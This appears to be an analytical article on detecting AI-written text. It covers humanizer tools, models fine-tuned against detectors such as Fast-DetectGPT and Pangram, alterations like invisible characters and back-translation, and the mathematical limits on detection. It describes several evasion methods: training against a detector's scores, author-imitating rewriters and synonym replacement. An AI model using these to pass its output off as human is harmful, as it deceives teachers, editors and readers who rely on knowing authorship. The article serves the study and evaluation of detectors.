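By August 2025, Pangram was catching between 90.3% and 100% of the text from each of 20 rewriting tools, and all of the text from ten of them. More fluent output was easier to detect, and most of the texts it missed were badly garbled. Users of these tools may therefore have to choose between text that Pangram catches and text that readers would reject. The literary excerpts from fine-tuned models are an exception, since they escaped detection and readers liked them.

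Pangram also had internal versions that caught nearly all humanized text, but it chose to accept more misses rather than release them, because they flagged more human writing. In May 2026, the company repeated that it would never reduce its overall miss rate if doing so meant more false positives.

Pangram reports that Pangram 4 detected the AI content in humanized text 98.83% of the time across 13 common tools, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). If each tool supplied the same number of texts and all the misses came from one tool, that tool would have got about 15% of its texts past the detector (13 × 1.17%), which is the most any of them could have achieved.

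By contrast, Pangram missed nearly all the humanized scientific abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Both results can be right, because the company tested common tools and had good reason to train on their output, while Pangram does poorly on scientific abstracts even when they haven't been humanized. But an average over 13 tools is a poor guide to a writer's chances of passing, because the writer needs only one tool that works and can check the result with Pangram before submitting it.

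### Models trained against a detector

A more direct method is to use a detector's scores in training, so that the model learns to write text the detector rates as human. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) did this with small models from Meta and Google. Detection performance fell by about 5 percentage points on average on scientific abstracts and by up to 35 on news. At a false positive rate of 5%, one of the best detectors caught 99% of the AI texts before the training and less than 20% afterwards.

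A model can fool one detector without writing like a person. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained three small open models to evade particular detectors and had them write Reddit comments. The table shows each detector's average AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| The models trained against | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
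|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both rely on token probabilities, so training a model against one also defeated the other. Their AUROC fell well below chance, which means they usually rated the human comment as more machine-like than the AI one. StyleDetect instead compares the style of a new text with known examples, using a network trained to tell individual human authors apart. The training barely affected StyleDetect, even when it was the target.

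StyleDetect had an advantage because the researchers gave it 100 examples of each model's writing from before the training. A teacher rarely knows which model a student used. But another detector that received the same examples and compared meaning instead of style reached only 0.64 to 0.67, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's result.

Rivera Soto and colleagues think the training fails because nobody writes in a style that is merely "not machine-like". A model that only moves away from its own habits doesn't pick up any particular person's. To test this, they built a rewriting tool that imitates one chosen author and also avoids detection. It got single Reddit comments past all nine detectors they tried, including the three based on style. The rewrites stayed fairly close to the original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with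 0.93 for an ordinary paraphrase.

None of these detectors was commercial. The only result here for Pangram comes from the company itself, which reports in *DAMAGE* that its detector stayed "fairly robust" against a model fine-tuned to defeat it.

### Altering the human texts as well

Nearly all tests of this kind alter the AI texts and leave the human ones untouched. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) object that human writing also goes through grammar checkers and formatting software before anyone scans it. In October 2026 they ran nine research detectors on two public collections and applied each alteration to both the human and the AI texts. They kept every threshold at the level that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts.

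The largest effect came from adding characters that a reader can't see. One detector, which scores a text by the average probability of its tokens, then flagged 98% of the human texts in the first collection. In the second, it flagged all 1,440. Its AUROC on the first collection shows how the usual kind of test hides this:

| Human texts | AI texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.752 |
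| Unaltered | Altered | 0.996 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.576 |

The detector was mainly reacting to the alteration, whoever had written the text. The usual test, which corresponds to the second row, alters only the AI texts, so it would suggest that the alteration had made the detector almost perfect. Across both collections, detection appeared to improve in the usual test for 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration. None showed a significant improvement when the human texts were altered too.

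The altered texts shared almost no three-character sequences with the originals, so the invisible characters must have been almost everywhere. Copying and pasting would hardly ever cause this, so the 98% is not an estimate of how often honest writers are falsely accused. The problem is also easy to fix. When Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters before scoring, the share of human texts flagged fell back to 1%.

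Translating a text into another language and back is a more ordinary alteration. RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 37% of the human texts in the second collection after they had been translated this way. Its AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 in the usual test but fell to 0.554 when both the human and AI texts had been translated. No cleaning step can restore the original wording after translation, and many honest writers use translation software.

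Synonym replacement had the opposite effect. It made both human and AI texts score as more human on detectors that use token probabilities, so it caused almost no false accusations. But it also made AI texts harder to detect. Binoculars detected only 30% of them, down from 74%.

The same criticism applies to commercial detectors, though the study didn't test any. According to a company figure cited by Kharisma, Pangram 4 labelled 0.01% of students' writing fully AI-generated after Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini had edited it, compared with 0.18% for an earlier version of the detector. This figure covers only light polishing and leaves out essays labelled Mixed. A fair comparison with the 98.83% for humanized AI text would use verdicts on human essays put through the same 13 tools. Those essays would contain a machine's wording, so "AI-assisted" would be a correct label, but "AI-generated"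 would overstate the AI's role.

### The best that any detector can do

A mathematical argument sets a limit on every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built. Imagine a list of all possible texts. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that a human-written text is *x*, and *M*(*x*) the probability that an AI-written text is *x*. The total variation distance between human and AI writing is

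$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x) - H(x)|$$

It is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if they have no texts in common. In an invented world with only three texts, the probabilities might be:

| Text | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

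A detector has to decide which texts on the list to flag. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts it catches, is the sum of *M*(*x*) over the flagged texts. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the sum of *H*(*x*) over the same texts. Therefore

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} \big(M(x) - H(x)\big) \le \sum_{x:\,M(x)>H(x)} \big(M(x) - H(x)\big) = \text{TV}$$

The inequality holds because the sum is largest when the detector flags exactly the texts that the model writes more often than people do. The differences over all texts sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the total of the absolute differences. In the example, the detector does best by flagging only C, which catches 40% of AI texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of 0.2. Flagging B as well would raise both rates by 30 points and leave the gap unchanged.

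So a detector with a false positive rate *f* can catch at most a fraction *f* + TV of AI texts. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, it will miss at least 79.99% of AI texts, whatever its design.

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues used this to derive a limit on AUROC, which is the area under the curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The curve can't rise above *f* + TV, and it can't rise above 1, which gives

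$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-\text{TV}} (f + \text{TV})\,df + \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For a distance of 0, it is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that the distance will shrink as models get better at imitating human writing, so even the best detector will eventually be of little use.

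The mathematics is correct, but the prediction depends on whether the distance between human and AI text shrinks. Capability alone doesn't seem to shrink it. Assistants have become far more capable since 2023, yet Pangram still catches most of what they write when nobody steers them. Base models and copies of GPT-4o trained on one author's books come much closer to passing as human. The argument therefore applies better to models someone could build to pass as human than to the assistants most people use.

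### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in 2024 that the limit applies to a single text, and that a larger sample can reveal a difference too small to see in one text. If someone in the three-text world collected 100 independent texts from one source, an AI source would write C about 40 times and a human source about 20 times. A detector that flags any source with at least 30 Cs would catch about 98% of AI sources and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

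In general, if the distance for one text is TV, a standard probability inequality shows that the distance for *n* independent texts is at least

$$\text{TV}_n \ge 1 - 2e^{-n\,\text{TV}^2/2}$$

The distance between human and AI writing approaches 1 as the number of texts grows, for any starting distance above 0. With a starting distance of 0.2, 200 texts guarantee a distance of at least 0.96. A longer text helps in the same way if its passages provide separate evidence.

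However, the number of texts needed grows quickly as the distance shrinks. At a distance of 0.02, the same guarantee would require 20,000 texts, 100 times as many. Mixing human and model writing also shrinks the distance. If a student has a model write only one essay in ten, the distance per essay is a tenth of what it would be if the model wrote them all.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this in practice by averaging each detector's scores over several texts from the same source. Five Reddit comments were enough to expose a model that had trained against Fast-DetectGPT. Five blog posts were enough to expose the researchers' own author-imitating tool, but it evaded detection even over 50 Reddit comments, the kind of text it had trained on. The researchers recommend judging a source by many texts, which schools, conferences and websites often already have as earlier essays, reviews or posts.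 An editor who has only one short story from an unknown writer can't do this.

### The distance that Pangram's figures imply

The inequality also works in reverse. If a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed the distance, then the measured gap is a minimum for the distance. For Pangram 4's English test texts, this minimum is

$$0.996604 - 0.000041 \approx 0.997$$

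The human and AI texts in that test were therefore almost completely distinct. The human texts were all web pages, and the AI texts may have differed from them in topic or format, which could account for some of the distance.

The same calculation for other tests gives very different results. The last two rows use the scientific abstracts that Meta's Muse-Glimmer rewrote for Nakajima and Mizuno.

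| AI texts | Detector | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's English test | Pangram 4 | 99.66% | 0.004% | 0.997 |
| Literary excerpts, prompted | Pangram | 97% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Literary excerpts, fine-tuned | Pangram | 3% | 0% | 0.03 |
| Muse-Glimmer's abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 20% | 0.02% | 0.20 |
| Muse-Glimmer's abstracts | One trained on Muse-Glimmer | 97% | about 1% | 0.96 |

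A distance is measured between two particular collections of text. A new prompt, a humanizer or a round of fine-tuning changes *M*(*x*), so the old distance no longer applies. A program that printed randomly chosen human texts would have a distance of 0 from human writing, even if every assistant were far from it. Pangram 4's near-perfect result on its own test therefore does not limit how close a steered or retrained model can come to human writing.

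A small minimum doesn't prove that a text is undetectable either. The two rows for Muse-Glimmer describe the same model's abstracts, but Pangram's verdicts show only that the distance is at least 0.20, while a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer shows that it is at least 0.96. The fine-tuned literary excerpts could be just as easy to recognise for a detector trained on enough prose of that kind. Failures by existing detectors, however many, can't prove that the excerpts are undetectable in principle, because that would require showing that the distance itself is small.
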